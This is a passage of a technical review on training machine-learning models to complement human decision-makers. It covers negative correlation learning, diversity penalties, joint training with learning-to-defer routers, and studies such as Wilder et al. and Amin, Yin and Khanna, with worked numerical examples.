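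Training each network separately ignores the ambiguity. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, credit Rosen with the first algorithm to use it, in 1996. Rosen trained networks one after another and penalised each for errors in the same direction as those of earlier networks. Liu and Yao then trained all the networks at once, a method they called negative correlation learning and described in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). The loss for network i is

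½(fi − t)² + λ·(fi − f̄)·(sum of fj − f̄ over the other networks).

Because the deviations add up to zero, the penalty equals −λ(fi − f̄)², so a network lowers its loss by moving away from the group's average. Liu and Yao's training rule changes each output in proportion to

(1 − λ)(fi − t) + λ(f̄ − t),

which mixes the network's own error with the group's. At λ = 0, the networks train separately. At λ = 1, only the group's error counts. In the example, the network that answers 8 moves up towards the truth at λ = 0, but moves further down at λ = 1, because the group's answer of 10.5 is too high.

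Brown and colleagues showed that this rule minimises the average squared error minus λ times the ambiguity, which connects it to Krogh and Vedelsby's formula. They proved that λ must stay below M/(M − 1), since beyond that the loss has no minimum. In their tests, the penalty helped most in large groups of simple networks. With twelve small networks predicting a chemical property of molecules, it reduced the squared error from 0.77 to 0.59. The gain shrank as the networks became more complex. On Boston house prices, the penalty did worse than bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, and boosting, which trains members in turn on earlier members' mistakes.

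*Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (Reeve and Brown, 2018) describes diversity as a kind of inverse regularisation, meaning that encouraging it gives the group more freedom to fit the data. That would explain the pattern, because complex networks already have plenty of freedom.

### A partner who cannot be retrained

These papers consider only groups of models, but the same algebra applies to a model paired with a person whose answers are fixed. Let x be what the model sees of a case, y the truth and h the person's answer. Write E[y|x] and E[h|x] for the average truth and the average human answer among cases with the same x. If the team's output is the plain average (f + h)/2, its expected squared error is smallest when its errors average out to zero for each x. Solving for f gives

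f = 2E[y|x] − E[h|x] = E[y|x] + (E[y|x] − E[h|x]).

The best model output is therefore the usual best estimate of the truth plus a correction for the person's predictable error. *Self-Error Adjustment* (Zou, 2025) derives a similar quantity for groups of models, the "complementary prediction", which would make the group's average exactly right. For two judges, it is 2t − h.

Suppose the truth is 10, the person habitually answers 12, and the team's answer is the average of the person's and the model's. If the model predicts 10, the team's answer is 11. A model trained for the team predicts 8, which makes the team's answer 10, although the model alone is off by 2. Negative correlation learning with a weaker penalty moves the model's prediction only part of the way from 10 to 8. Its training update is zero when the model predicts (2t − λh)/(2 − λ), where t is the truth, h is the person's answer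 and λ is the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty weight λ | Model's output | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 9.33 | 10.67 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 8 |

When λ is above 1, the model overcorrects. Its output falls without bound as λ approaches 2, the limit that Brown and colleagues give for two members.

If the person later says 10, the team's answer becomes 9, but with an ordinary model it would have been exactly right. The specialised model gives a better team answer only while the person's answer stays above 11. The team could therefore get worse if the person learns from past mistakes, if a colleague takes over, or if the person sees the model's 8 and lowers their answer.

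Whether 9 is a mistake depends on why the person said 10. Substituting the best f into the average gives

team's answer = E[y|x] + ½(h − E[h|x]).

This prediction is an ordinary model's prediction plus half the gap between the person's prediction and their usual prediction for such cases. If the person went below their usual 12 because they noticed something missing from the model's inputs, the truth may well be below 10. But if they have just stopped overestimating, the gap carries no information and the adjustment makes the prediction worse.

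The formula also shows that the model can't offset human errors unrelated to x. A model can cancel a doctor's tendency to overestimate a certain kind of risk, but not a one-off slip. If the person's answers scatter around 12 with a standard deviation of 4 for reasons unrelated to x, the team's answer will have a standard deviation of 2 whatever the model has learned.

A flexible combination rule can make the same correction without retraining the model. In the example, it could leave the model at 10 and subtract 2 from the person's answer before averaging. Given a record of past answers, it could do this separately for each kind of case. It could also replace the weight of one half with a better one. Suppose that, for a given x, the truth varies with a standard deviation of 1, the person's answers vary with a standard deviation of 2, and the two correlate at 0.5. A weight of one half on the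 person's gap gives the team an error variance of 1, the same as ignoring the person, while a weight of one quarter reduces it to 0.75.

Retraining a model to do well when its prediction is averaged with a person's makes sense mainly when nobody can change the averaging rule, as with a manager who always averages a forecast with their own guess. If the rule can be changed, developers can train it together with the model, and can also train a policy for when to ask the person. Retraining for an average also makes the model's output misleading for anyone who uses it alone.

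### Why low correlation is a bad target

When the answers are numbers, a team can do better than a router that always picks the better answer, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if the true value is 10, the answers 8 and 12 average to it. For yes/no questions, Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a rule whose probability always lies between the two judges' probabilities can't beat the better judge on every case. If both judges give the right answer too little probability, their average does too.

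For right and wrong labels, making a model worse can lower its error correlation with a person. In the earlier example, the person and the model each err on 20% of cases with a phi of 0.4, so both are wrong on 10.4%. If randomly chosen right answers from the model are made wrong until it errs on 35% of cases, it loses 18.75% of its right answers. It therefore also loses 18.75% of the 9.6% of cases where only the person was wrong, or 1.8% of all cases. Both are then wrong on 12.2% of cases, but phi falls to about 0.27.

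| | Original model | Spoiled model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 20% | 35% |
| Error correlation (phi) | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Exactly one judge wrong | 19.2% | 30.6% |
| Both judges wrong | 10.4% | 12.2% |
| Oracle accuracy | 89.6% | 87.8% |

The spoiled model looks more complementary by two common measures, since its errors correlate less with the person's and it disagrees with the person more often. But it is less accurate and corrects fewer of the person's mistakes. If the training loss were the model's error rate plus phi times a weight, the spoiled model would have the lower loss for any weight above about 1.2.

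Penalising the share of cases that both judges get wrong avoids this problem, because random spoiling can only increase that share. The penalty in effect gives extra weight to the cases the person gets wrong. With more than two judges, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models tested failed together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as often as a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted.

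The same confusion affects the choice of models for a group. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined five measures of diversity in groups of language models. One is the share of cases that at least one of two models gets wrong. This equals twice their average error rate minus the share that both get wrong, so in the example it rises from 29.6% to 42.8%. In groups of three models on three benchmarks, its rank correlation with the average error rate was at least 0.967, so it mostly measured how weak the models were.

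Each of Kim's groups had a member that correctly answered some question the best member got wrong. But a majority vote beat the best member in only 9.95% of groups on one benchmark, 4.68% on the second and 0.61% on the third. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) describes how a vote can waste disagreement. Three models disagree just as much when one of them is right as when two are, but the vote gives the right answer only when two are.

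### What diversity penalties did to neural networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 groups of image classifiers with four penalties that encouraged or discouraged disagreement. They added the penalties to the ordinary training loss, which rewards random mistakes less directly than minimising phi would. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 groups of small networks. Among 134 groups of large networks, it worsened 61% and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a group of three networks trained without a penalty classified 71.5% of images correctly. A moderate penalty lowered this to 71.1% and a strong one to 70.2%.

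Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to changes in predictions that were already right. If two networks each give the true label a probability of 0.99, they can disagree substantially only if one becomes less sure. If its probability drops to 0.60, the average falls to about 0.80, and the other network has almost no room to compensate. Avoiding this would require knowing in advance which predictions will be wrong. The test images on which the penalty most increased disagreement were largely ones that an ordinary group of networks would have classified correctly. The penalty harmed small networks less because they made fewer confident, correct predictions. Large networks that predicted numbers could still benefit, which fits the explanation because an overestimate can offset an underestimate.

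A model trained to disagree with a person would face the same problem on every case that both would otherwise get right. As models improve, these cases make up a larger share of the total, unless the person is often wrong. The penalty would be safer if it applied only where the person's recorded answer was wrong.

Training networks directly on the group's loss, which corresponds to λ = 1, also failed. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) compared it with separate training for eight groups of networks on ImageNet. Separate training was more accurate in every case, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% when trained separately and 62.7% when trained together.

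The networks had shifted their outputs in opposite directions, so the shifts cancelled in the average. This made the networks look diverse without adding any information. Under full joint training, removing each network's constant offset typically eliminated about half of the apparent diversity in tests on numerical predictions. Leaving out some of the networks raised the error sharply, because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled.

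A person with fixed answers can't take part in such an arrangement. The model's 8 corrects an error that the person really makes, so the correction is more likely to work on new cases. But the model depends on its partner in the same way. Jeffares and colleagues observed the problem mainly when λ was close to 1, so a weaker penalty might avoid much of it.

Recent work on language models has been no more encouraging. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained small language models one after another on simple stories, rewarding each for predictions that differed from those of an earlier model. The earlier model was fixed during this training, as a person would be. On text from Simple English Wikipedia, groups of these models had an average loss of 7.66 to 7.69, depending on how Yunis measured disagreement, compared with 7.68 for models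 that differed only in their random starting points. None of these differences was significant. Yunis points out that this method rewards disagreement even when the earlier model is right.

Training networks to differ in their internal features, rather than their predictions, worked for images but not for language. Yunis trained image networks to represent pictures differently from earlier ones, then used their combined features to classify a new collection of photographs. They reached 35.7% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for an ordinary group of networks. When he tried this with language models, their features became different but their predictions stayed similar.

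Zou reports that his method, which adjusts the balance between each model's accuracy and the group's diversity, consistently outperformed negative correlation learning on several public datasets. *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) also found it effective to train networks one after another, each learning features that the earlier ones had not. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), a penalty on correlated features made a network with several output branches better at detecting unfamiliar images, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Better detection could help a router decide when to consult a person, even if the model's own answers don't improve.

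Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained networks without a diversity penalty but chose settings, such as the temperature and when to stop training, by the group's performance instead of each network's own. This generally matched or improved on the results of tuning each network separately, though the size of the gain varied considerably between tasks. A developer could apply the same idea to a model with a human partner by training several ordinary versions and keeping the one that gives the best team results on cases the person has already judged.

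## Training a classifier jointly with its human partner

Developers can train several versions of a model and keep the one that works best with a person, but they have still trained each version for its own accuracy. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) instead put the team's result into the training loss. They trained the classifier together with a rule for when to ask the person, with a penalty for each question. They compared this with the usual procedure, in which developers train the classifier first, freeze it, and then fit the rule to it.

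### An objective for the whole team

Each training case has features x, a true label y, and a label h that a person gave in the past. The system sees x and either answers alone or pays a cost c to see h first. Let q(x) be 1 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't, m(x) its answer alone, and m(x, h) its answer after seeing the person's label. If u scores an answer against the truth (1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the simplest case), the team's expected utility is

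E[ q(x)·(u(y, m(x, h)) − c) + (1 − q(x))·u(y, m(x)) ].

Ordinary training uses only u(y, m(x)), on every case. The cost c puts errors and questions on the same scale, so at c = 0.1, asking the human is worthwhile if it prevents more than one error per ten questions.

Unlike the penalties on shared errors, this objective does not measure how much the human's and the model's errors overlap. Training may change the overlap, but only as a by-product of lowering the team's loss.

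### Mixing the two predictions during training

Gradient descent can't improve a yes/no decision directly, because a tiny change in a network's parameters usually leaves the decision as it was. During training, Wilder and colleagues therefore let q take any value between 0 and 1. The simplest loss for a case is then

q·(loss of the answer given after asking) + (1 − q)·(loss of the model's own answer) + c·q.

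The factor 1 − q shifts training toward cases where the system will not ask the human. If q is 0.9 for some kind of case, the model's mistakes there count only a tenth as much as in ordinary training, so its capacity is better used on other cases.

Training with this loss was often unstable, so the researchers mixed the two predictions first and computed the loss of the mixture:

ℓ(y, q·h + (1 − q)·m) + c·q.

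Here m is the model's list of probabilities, and h is a list with a 1 for the person's label and a 0 for every other label. When the system asks the person, it returns their label unchanged, which worked better than learning a separate correction to it.

In this version, how much each case affects the model's training also depends on whether the person was right. If ℓ is the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label), each case's ordinary gradient is multiplied by a weight, which is the model's share of the mixture's probability for the true label. The table gives this weight when the model gives the true label a probability of 0.5.

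| q | Weight if the person was right | Weight if the person was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 |

Cases the person got wrong have their full effect on the model's training, while cases the person got right have almost none when q is high. The person's mistakes also lower q, because the mixture does badly when it relies on a wrong label. Since q depends only on x, it decreases for the kinds of cases that people often get wrong, not for individual mistakes.

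After training, the system consults the human when (1 − q) times the model's highest probability is less than q. If q = 0.4, it consults the human when the model's highest probability is 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 is less than 0.4, but not when it is 0.9, because 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 is greater than 0.4.

The baseline trains the same kind of model on all cases without the person, freezes it, and then fits q to the team objective. The model therefore can't adapt to the person's weaknesses, although the baseline's rule can still adapt to the model's.

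### Calculating what an answer is worth

The other method estimates the value of information, which is how much better the team can expect to do if it asks the person. It uses three networks. One predicts the true label from the features, another predicts what the person will say, and the third predicts the true label from the features and the person's answer.

Suppose the first network gives a slide of tissue a 30% chance of showing cancer, and pathologists are right 90% of the time whether or not cancer is present. If the system doesn't ask a pathologist, its best answer is "healthy", which is right 70% of the time. If it asks and the pathologist says "cancer", the probability of cancer rises to 79%, so the system changes its answer. Asking therefore raises its accuracy on such slides to 90%, which is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.2. If the first network gives only a 5%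 chance of cancer, a pathologist's "cancer" raises it to just 32%. Asking then has no benefit, because the system would answer "healthy" either way.

The example treats the pathologist's errors as independent of the features. With enough data, however, the third network can learn any dependence between the two and so avoid double counting.

In the baseline, each network learns only to fit its own target, and a calibration step follows. The joint version trains all three networks on the team's loss. It replaces each choice of the best answer with an average that favours better answers, and replaces the decision to ask with a value of q that rises with the benefit of asking. These changes make the whole calculation differentiable, so training can use errors in the final result to correct all three networks. The researchers refit the calibration at intervals because the calculation is meaningless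 if the probabilities are wrong.

With two labels and a utility of 1 or 0, the published formula keeps q between about 0.44 and 0.56, so unless the researchers scaled the utilities, the training loss on every case was close to that of an even mixture. The focus of the first network's training would then shift mainly towards cases where the person's label doesn't lead to the right answer, and much less towards cases where the system is unlikely to ask for that label.

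### Results on galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks. The first came from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The researchers used 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. The human label came from a single volunteer. The true label was the consensus of more than thirty, so a mistake that most volunteers make would count as correct.

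The second task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 slides from the CAMELYON16 challenge. The human label came from a panel of pathologists working under realistic time pressure, and the true label came from an expert with unlimited time. Another 270 slides had no panel labels, so the researchers used them for pretraining. A large image network first turned each slide into a map of suspicious areas. The researchers jointly trained small networks whose only inputs were summaries of this map, such as the size of the largest suspicious area.

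The table shows how much joint training reduced the team's total loss (errors plus the cost of questions) for the value-of-information method, as a percentage of the frozen baseline's loss. The columns give the lowest, average and highest reduction across question costs from 0 to 0.2. A negative number means that joint training increased the loss for at least one question cost.

| Task | Network | Lowest | Average | Highest |
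|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 21.8 | 38.9 | 73.3 |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 2.1 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 units | −1.1 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Slides | One layer | −3.1 | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| Slides | Two layers, 20 units | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Slides | Two layers, 50 units | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Slides, missed cancers count double | One layer | −1.3 | 5.1 | 15.2 |
| Slides, missed cancers count double | Two layers, 20 units | −0.8 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
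| Slides, missed cancers count double | Two layers, 50 units | −0.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

In five of the nine rows, the joint model did slightly worse than its baseline at one or more costs, although Wilder and colleagues write that the joint models beat or tied their baselines throughout. With the mixture method, joint training reduced the loss on galaxies by 10% to 15% for one-layer networks and by 29% for two-layer networks. On the slides, it reduced the loss by up to 20% for one-layer networks but made no difference for two-layer networks with 50 units.

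The galaxy results are solid, since all the differences were statistically significant. On the slides, only the mixture method gave clearly significant differences. For the value-of-information method, even the largest gaps in two comparisons reached only p < 0.15. The teams' total loss was around 0.15 per slide, so a 2% reduction is 0.003 per slide, or less than half an error over all 127. The researchers also trained joint models with several weights on the cost of asking and reported the best one at each cost. They describe no such selection for the frozen models, so selection may explain some of the smallest gains.

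### How the errors moved

To see what joint training had changed, Wilder and colleagues compared two-layer networks with 50 units, using the value-of-information method. On the galaxies, the jointly trained system sent the human fewer images from the largest class, which made up more than 70% of the total and was easy for the model, and more from the classes that were hard for the model. The human and model together made fewer errors on two of these smaller classes and no more errors on the largest.

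On one of the two classes, the jointly trained model made more errors than the frozen one when it worked alone, but fewer when it worked with the person. The researchers say that the small increase in questions can't fully explain this. The model seems to have become less accurate on images in the class that it could hand to a volunteer, and more accurate on others that it had to classify itself. A developer who compared the two models by their solo accuracy on this class would have chosen the frozen one, even though it made more errors with the person.

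Using two features, the researchers found a region that contained only 10% of the slides but more than 68% of the pathologists' errors. The frozen model was wrong on 29% of the slides in this region, while the jointly trained model made no errors there. The jointly trained model made more errors than the frozen model in another region, where the pathologists were almost always right. Overall, the team's loss fell by 2%.

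Joint training should produce this pattern, but a tenth of 127 slides is only about 13, so the fall from 29% to zero is a difference of about four slides. The galaxy data, with 4,000 test images, are much better evidence that errors moved.

Joint training need not move the model's errors away from the person's, as it did in the slide example. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, half of them hard and half easy, and sends all the hard ones to the person. The person gets 100 of the hard cases and 50 of the easy ones wrong. An ordinary model gets 200 hard and 60 easy cases wrong. Joint training puts little weight on the hard cases, because the model will never have to answer them, so a jointly trained model gets 300 of them wrong but only 30 of the easy ones. The table assumes that, within each half, the person's and the model's errors are unrelated.

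| | Ordinary model | Jointly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors alone | 260 | 330 |
| Team's errors | 160 | 130 |
| Both judges wrong | 46 | 63 |
| Error correlation (phi) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Oracle accuracy | 95.4% | 93.7% |

The team improves even though the errors overlap more and oracle accuracy falls. A model's errors don't matter on cases the system always gives to the person. The jointly trained model depends on the rule it was trained with. If the person is unavailable and the model has to answer the hard cases too, it will make 70 more errors than the ordinary model.

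### Why small models gained more

A small network can't fit every kind of case well, so training determines which errors it makes. Ordinary training minimizes the network's total error, even if the person makes the same errors that remain. Joint training can leave the network's errors in cases the person will answer. Where the errors fall matters more when some kinds of error are worse than others.

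The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On galaxies, one-layer networks gained far more than two-layer networks with the value-of-information method, but less with the mixture method. Going from 50 to 100 units made almost no difference. Doubling the penalty for a missed cancer raised the average gain from 0.0% to 1.7% for the largest network tested on the slides, but hardly changed it for the other two.

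Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out the effect of model size in theory. They compare joint training with staged training, in which the classifier first minimises its own error and a router then learns when to use the person instead. They measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the family can assign labels in every possible way. Write dH for the VC dimension of the classifiers and dR for that of the routers. For yes/no labels, the gap between the two approaches in the worst case satisfies

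1/(dH + 1) ≤ gap ≤ dR/dH.

The gap is the largest extra team error that staged training can produce across all possible data and people. The lower bound holds for every family of classifiers, but the upper bound is guaranteed only for suitably chosen families.

The lower bound comes from an example. Suppose there are four kinds of case, almost equally common, and a classifier can get any three right but not all four. In staged training, the classifier gets the rarest kind wrong. If the person also gets that kind wrong, the team fails on nearly 25% of cases, whichever judge the router chooses. In joint training, the classifier instead gets wrong a kind that the person always gets right, the router sends that kind to the person, and the team makes no errors. If the classifier could handle any 999 of 1,000 equally common kinds, staged training would add errors on only about 0.1% of cases.

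At the other extreme, a family of classifiers may include the best possible one, which gives the most probable label for every x. That classifier is also the best on any subset of cases a router leaves to it, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy on some cases to gain accuracy on others. This holds for routing, but not for averaging numerical answers.

Charusaie and colleagues checked the trend on CIFAR-10 photographs with a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the others. The advantage of joint training shrank as they made the classifier larger. Real people rarely have such clear strengths, so this test probably exaggerates the advantage.

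Joint training also needs more human labels, because it can learn only from cases that the person has judged. Staged training can fit the classifier on every case with a known answer and use the person's labels only for the router. In the same experiment, staged training did better when most images had no expert label. Pretraining the joint model on the images without expert labels helped, but it still did worse than staged training when expert labels were scarce. Charusaie and colleagues propose asking the person to label only the cases that would help determine where they make errors. In theory this greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but the proof assumes that the features predict the person's errors perfectly.

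### What this implies for large models

By this theory, joint training should gain less with today's large models, which are far more flexible than the networks used on galaxies and slides. Charusaie and colleagues point out that even a very flexible classifier may need to defer to a person, for example because the person has information the model lacks. A small gain from joint training means only that developers can train the classifier without knowing how the person performs. Large models can also fall short of the best possible classifier for reasons other than limited flexibility, such as too little data on a specialised task, and the theorem doesn't rule out a benefit from joint training in those cases.

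Another reason to leave the model alone is that retraining modern pretrained models can be prohibitively expensive, as Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) note in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. They keep the model fixed and learn only when to defer to the expert. For a fixed model, the best rule is to defer whenever the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for asking.

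Joint training can damage the classifier. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, studied losses that treat "ask expert 1", "ask expert 2" and so on as extra labels competing with the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, a classifier trained alone was right on about 91% of images. Under one such loss, the classifier's own accuracy was 83.1% with eight experts and 68.0% with 32. Unlike on the galaxies, this drop in accuracy did not help the whole system, which did worse than the classifier trained alone.

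Montreuil and colleagues avoid the damage by separating the two tasks. One part of their loss trains the classifier on the true labels, and another trains estimates of how likely each expert is to be right. On pictures of clothing, training both parts at once in separate networks changed team accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points compared with training one after the other. This is expected, because the classifier's part of the loss doesn't depend on the experts. Sharing one network between both parts raised team accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points, apparently because the experts' labels helped the network learn better features. The networks were small, so the size of this benefit in a large pretrained model is unknown.

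Simpler methods may make even a learned router unnecessary. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) decides when to consult an expert using conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. On two datasets, this approach was about as accurate as methods that learn to defer, with up to 91.3% fewer expert-labelled examples.

Developers of language models have applied parts of this idea to systems in which a small model can pass questions to a larger one. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) leaves the words, or parts of words, that both models predict wrongly out of the small model's training loss, so that its limited capacity goes to what it can learn. The mixture loss with a human partner, by contrast, gives full weight to the person's mistakes even if the model cannot correct them. *Gatekeeper* (2025) fine-tunes the small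 model to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which helps the system decide when to defer.

*Compositional RL* (2026) is the closest counterpart to the team objective in work on language models. It rewards one model for the result of a whole system of models while the others stay fixed. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training favours those that lead to a better system result than the average for that question. What the partners would have achieved without the model is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels out and doesn't have to be measured.

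If people see the model's output before answering, using them in place of those partners would require a new human response for each of a very large number of training attempts. Wilder and colleagues could reuse one stored label per case for every version of the model because their volunteers and pathologists had answered without seeing its output.

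## Training a model on the cases people get wrong or the information they lack

When people read a model's advice before they decide, training the model to improve the team's result requires an assumption about when they follow that advice. Mahmood, Lu and Yin do this in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* by assuming that people accept the model's answer whenever their own confidence falls below a threshold. Three newer systems take different approaches. One manages people's trust, another looks for evidence missing from a recommendation, and the third learns to combine a model's output with labels from people it has no earlier data on.

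### One model to agree and another to correct

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people keep their own answer when they are confident, and that when they are unsure, they follow the model with a probability equal to the share of confident cases on which the model agreed with them. People are therefore more likely to ignore the model when they need help if it often contradicts them when they are confident.

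Suppose a person is right on half of the cases they feel unsure about. The table compares three systems under this assumption.

| System | Agreement on confident cases | System's accuracy on unsure cases | Team's accuracy on unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to correct errors | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| Compromise | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Two models with a switch | 95% | 80% | 78.5% |

The compromise model slightly outperforms the model trained to correct errors, even though it is worse on the cases where its advice matters. Using two models avoids the choice. An aligned model learns to predict people's answers where they are confident, and a complementary model learns the right answers where they are not.

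This account of trust has some experimental support. In three randomised experiments, Lu and Yin (2021, *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*) found that people's reliance on a model depends on how often it agrees with them when they feel confident. The effect changed once people learned the model's overall accuracy. The exact formula, in which trust equals the rate of agreement, is an assumption.

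Under this assumption, advice never changes a confident person's answer, so the aligned model can repeat their mistakes without affecting the final decision. In practice, a confident doctor might reconsider after a model contradicts them, which can't happen if the model repeats their mistake.

The switch shows the person the answer from whichever model is more confident. If the aligned model has 90% confidence that people will say "gas pump" and the complementary model has 50% confidence in its own answer, the person sees the aligned model's answer. If the figures are 40% and 70%, as they might be for a dog breed, the person sees the complementary model's answer. The rule doesn't require a measure of the person's confidence. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that it comes close to a switch that uses one, provided that the aligned model is always more confident than the complementary model on cases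 where the person is confident, and that any wrong switches on the other cases reduce accuracy only slightly.

They also prove that training a single model for both goals can force a steep tradeoff, but the proof concerns models such as logistic regression, where the same few parameters have to handle both kinds of case. Because the switch uses only the features of the case, a large enough single network could in principle produce the same advice as the pair.

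### When shared errors build trust

Part of the analysis assumes that the person's and the model's errors are independent once the true label is known. For yes/no questions, if the person errs on a share eH of the confident cases and the model on a share eA, they then disagree on

(1 − eH)·eA + eH·(1 − eA)

of those cases. With error rates of 10% and 20%, this is 26%. The appendix notes that the formula fails for correlated errors, which need additional parameters. With two labels, phi is enough, because the judges disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. The disagreement is therefore

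eH + eA − 2·P(both wrong),

which is lower than the independent value by 2·phi·√(eH(1−eH)·eA(1−eA)). At phi = 0.4, it falls from 26% to about 16%, so an unsure person would follow the model 84% of the time instead of 74%. With more than two labels, we would also need to know how often both judges choose the same wrong answer.

The assumption that errors are independent doesn't suit the aligned model, because a model trained on people's answers can also learn their mistakes. If errors were independent, the model could only agree more with a mostly accurate person by becoming more accurate, and even a perfect model would disagree on the 10% of cases the person gets wrong. The proof about the switch doesn't rely on independence, but the estimate of how much two models gain over one does.

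### Simulated people making simulated decisions

In their first test, Amin, Yin and Khanna simulated college applicants from two groups and a committee that judged them. Test scores were more informative for one group and school grades for the other, and the committee was confident only about the first group. The advantage of using two models grew with the difference between the groups and was largest when the groups were equally common.

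The second test used some human data, 4,644 labels that people in a pilot study had given to 500 images from WoofNette. WoofNette is a collection of photographs of five kinds of everyday object and five dog breeds. The researchers used agreement between people as a proxy for confidence and trained a network to estimate it for the remaining images. They then drew simulated answers from confusion matrices and used the trust formula to decide when the simulated people followed advice. No real person saw the advice, so the test can't show whether the system would keep people's trust.

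The table gives accuracy in per cent. The simulated people were right on 65.1% of images without advice.

| System | System alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Aligned model | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| Complementary model | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Two models with the confidence switch | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The complementary model was almost nine points less accurate than the standard one, but teaming it with a person gave slightly better results. The single model trained for the team showed the clearest complementarity, because the team was almost six points more accurate than both the person and the model alone. The pair of models produced the best team, but the two models were 7.5 points more accurate without the person.

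The researchers stopped training the models early, at about human accuracy, so that people would still have something to contribute. They applied this limit to each specialist separately, so the pair could become much more accurate than any single model in the comparison. This probably explains much of the pair's advantage. A fairer test would have included a single model that was also right on about 83% of images.

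### The value of a signal beyond an existing recommendation

A model can also help by providing evidence that the person doesn't have. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analyse yes/no decisions in which the person and the AI share some of their evidence. They argue that reducing this overlap can make the team more accurate even if the AI doesn't improve. Suppose the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time. By their formula, a person who gives their own judgment and the AI's equal weight is right 81% of the time if they already have 80% of the AI's evidence, and 86% if they have only 20%.

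People may not give the AI that much weight. Using data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help, Kong and colleagues estimated that people gave the AI's information only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. If people underweight the AI by this much, the same reduction in overlap would raise accuracy from 81% to 84%.

In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to find such evidence. The model receives a recommendation and a text, such as a radiologist's report, and lists findings in the text that the recommendation doesn't already reflect. The value of the findings is how much adding them to the recommendation raises the best attainable payoff. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the payoff is accuracy.

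Suppose an image model gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of heart trouble, and 60 of them have it. With only this prediction, the best decision is "yes" for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. The reports mention fluid around the lungs for 50 patients, 45 of whom have heart trouble. Of the other 50, 35 don't have it. Answering "yes" only when the report mentions fluid is right for 45 + 35 = 80 patients, so the finding adds 0.20 to accuracy.

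A finding that predicts heart trouble well may add nothing if the image model already accounts for it. A new finding may also add nothing if it never changes the best decision.

This measure comes from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which also uses it in reverse to measure what people's decisions could add to a model's predictions. The measure describes the best case, which requires the decision maker to know how to use the findings.

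Guo and colleagues turn the measure into a training reward in three steps:

1. A language model lists the findings that occur across all the texts and marks which ones each text contains. A regression then estimates how the findings and the recommendation together predict the outcome.
2. For each training case, the researchers select the smallest set of findings in the text that most improves the payoff, and fine-tune the model to produce that set.
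3. The model generates twelve lists for each case, and reinforcement learning favours those that improve the payoff more than the average list does. A list earns nothing if it includes a finding that isn't in the text. When no finding would help, an empty list earns the full reward.

The researchers know the right answer when they select the lists of findings used for training. A model that learns to imitate these lists may therefore mention mainly the findings that support its own prediction. Some of the measured value could come from this selection rather than from the findings themselves.

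### Hearts, toxic replies and paper reviews

Guo and colleagues first checked whether ComplLLM could recover information they had hidden. They built artificial recommendations that ignored two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. ComplLLM scored 0.67 and the next best method 0.42 on a measure that combines missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect.

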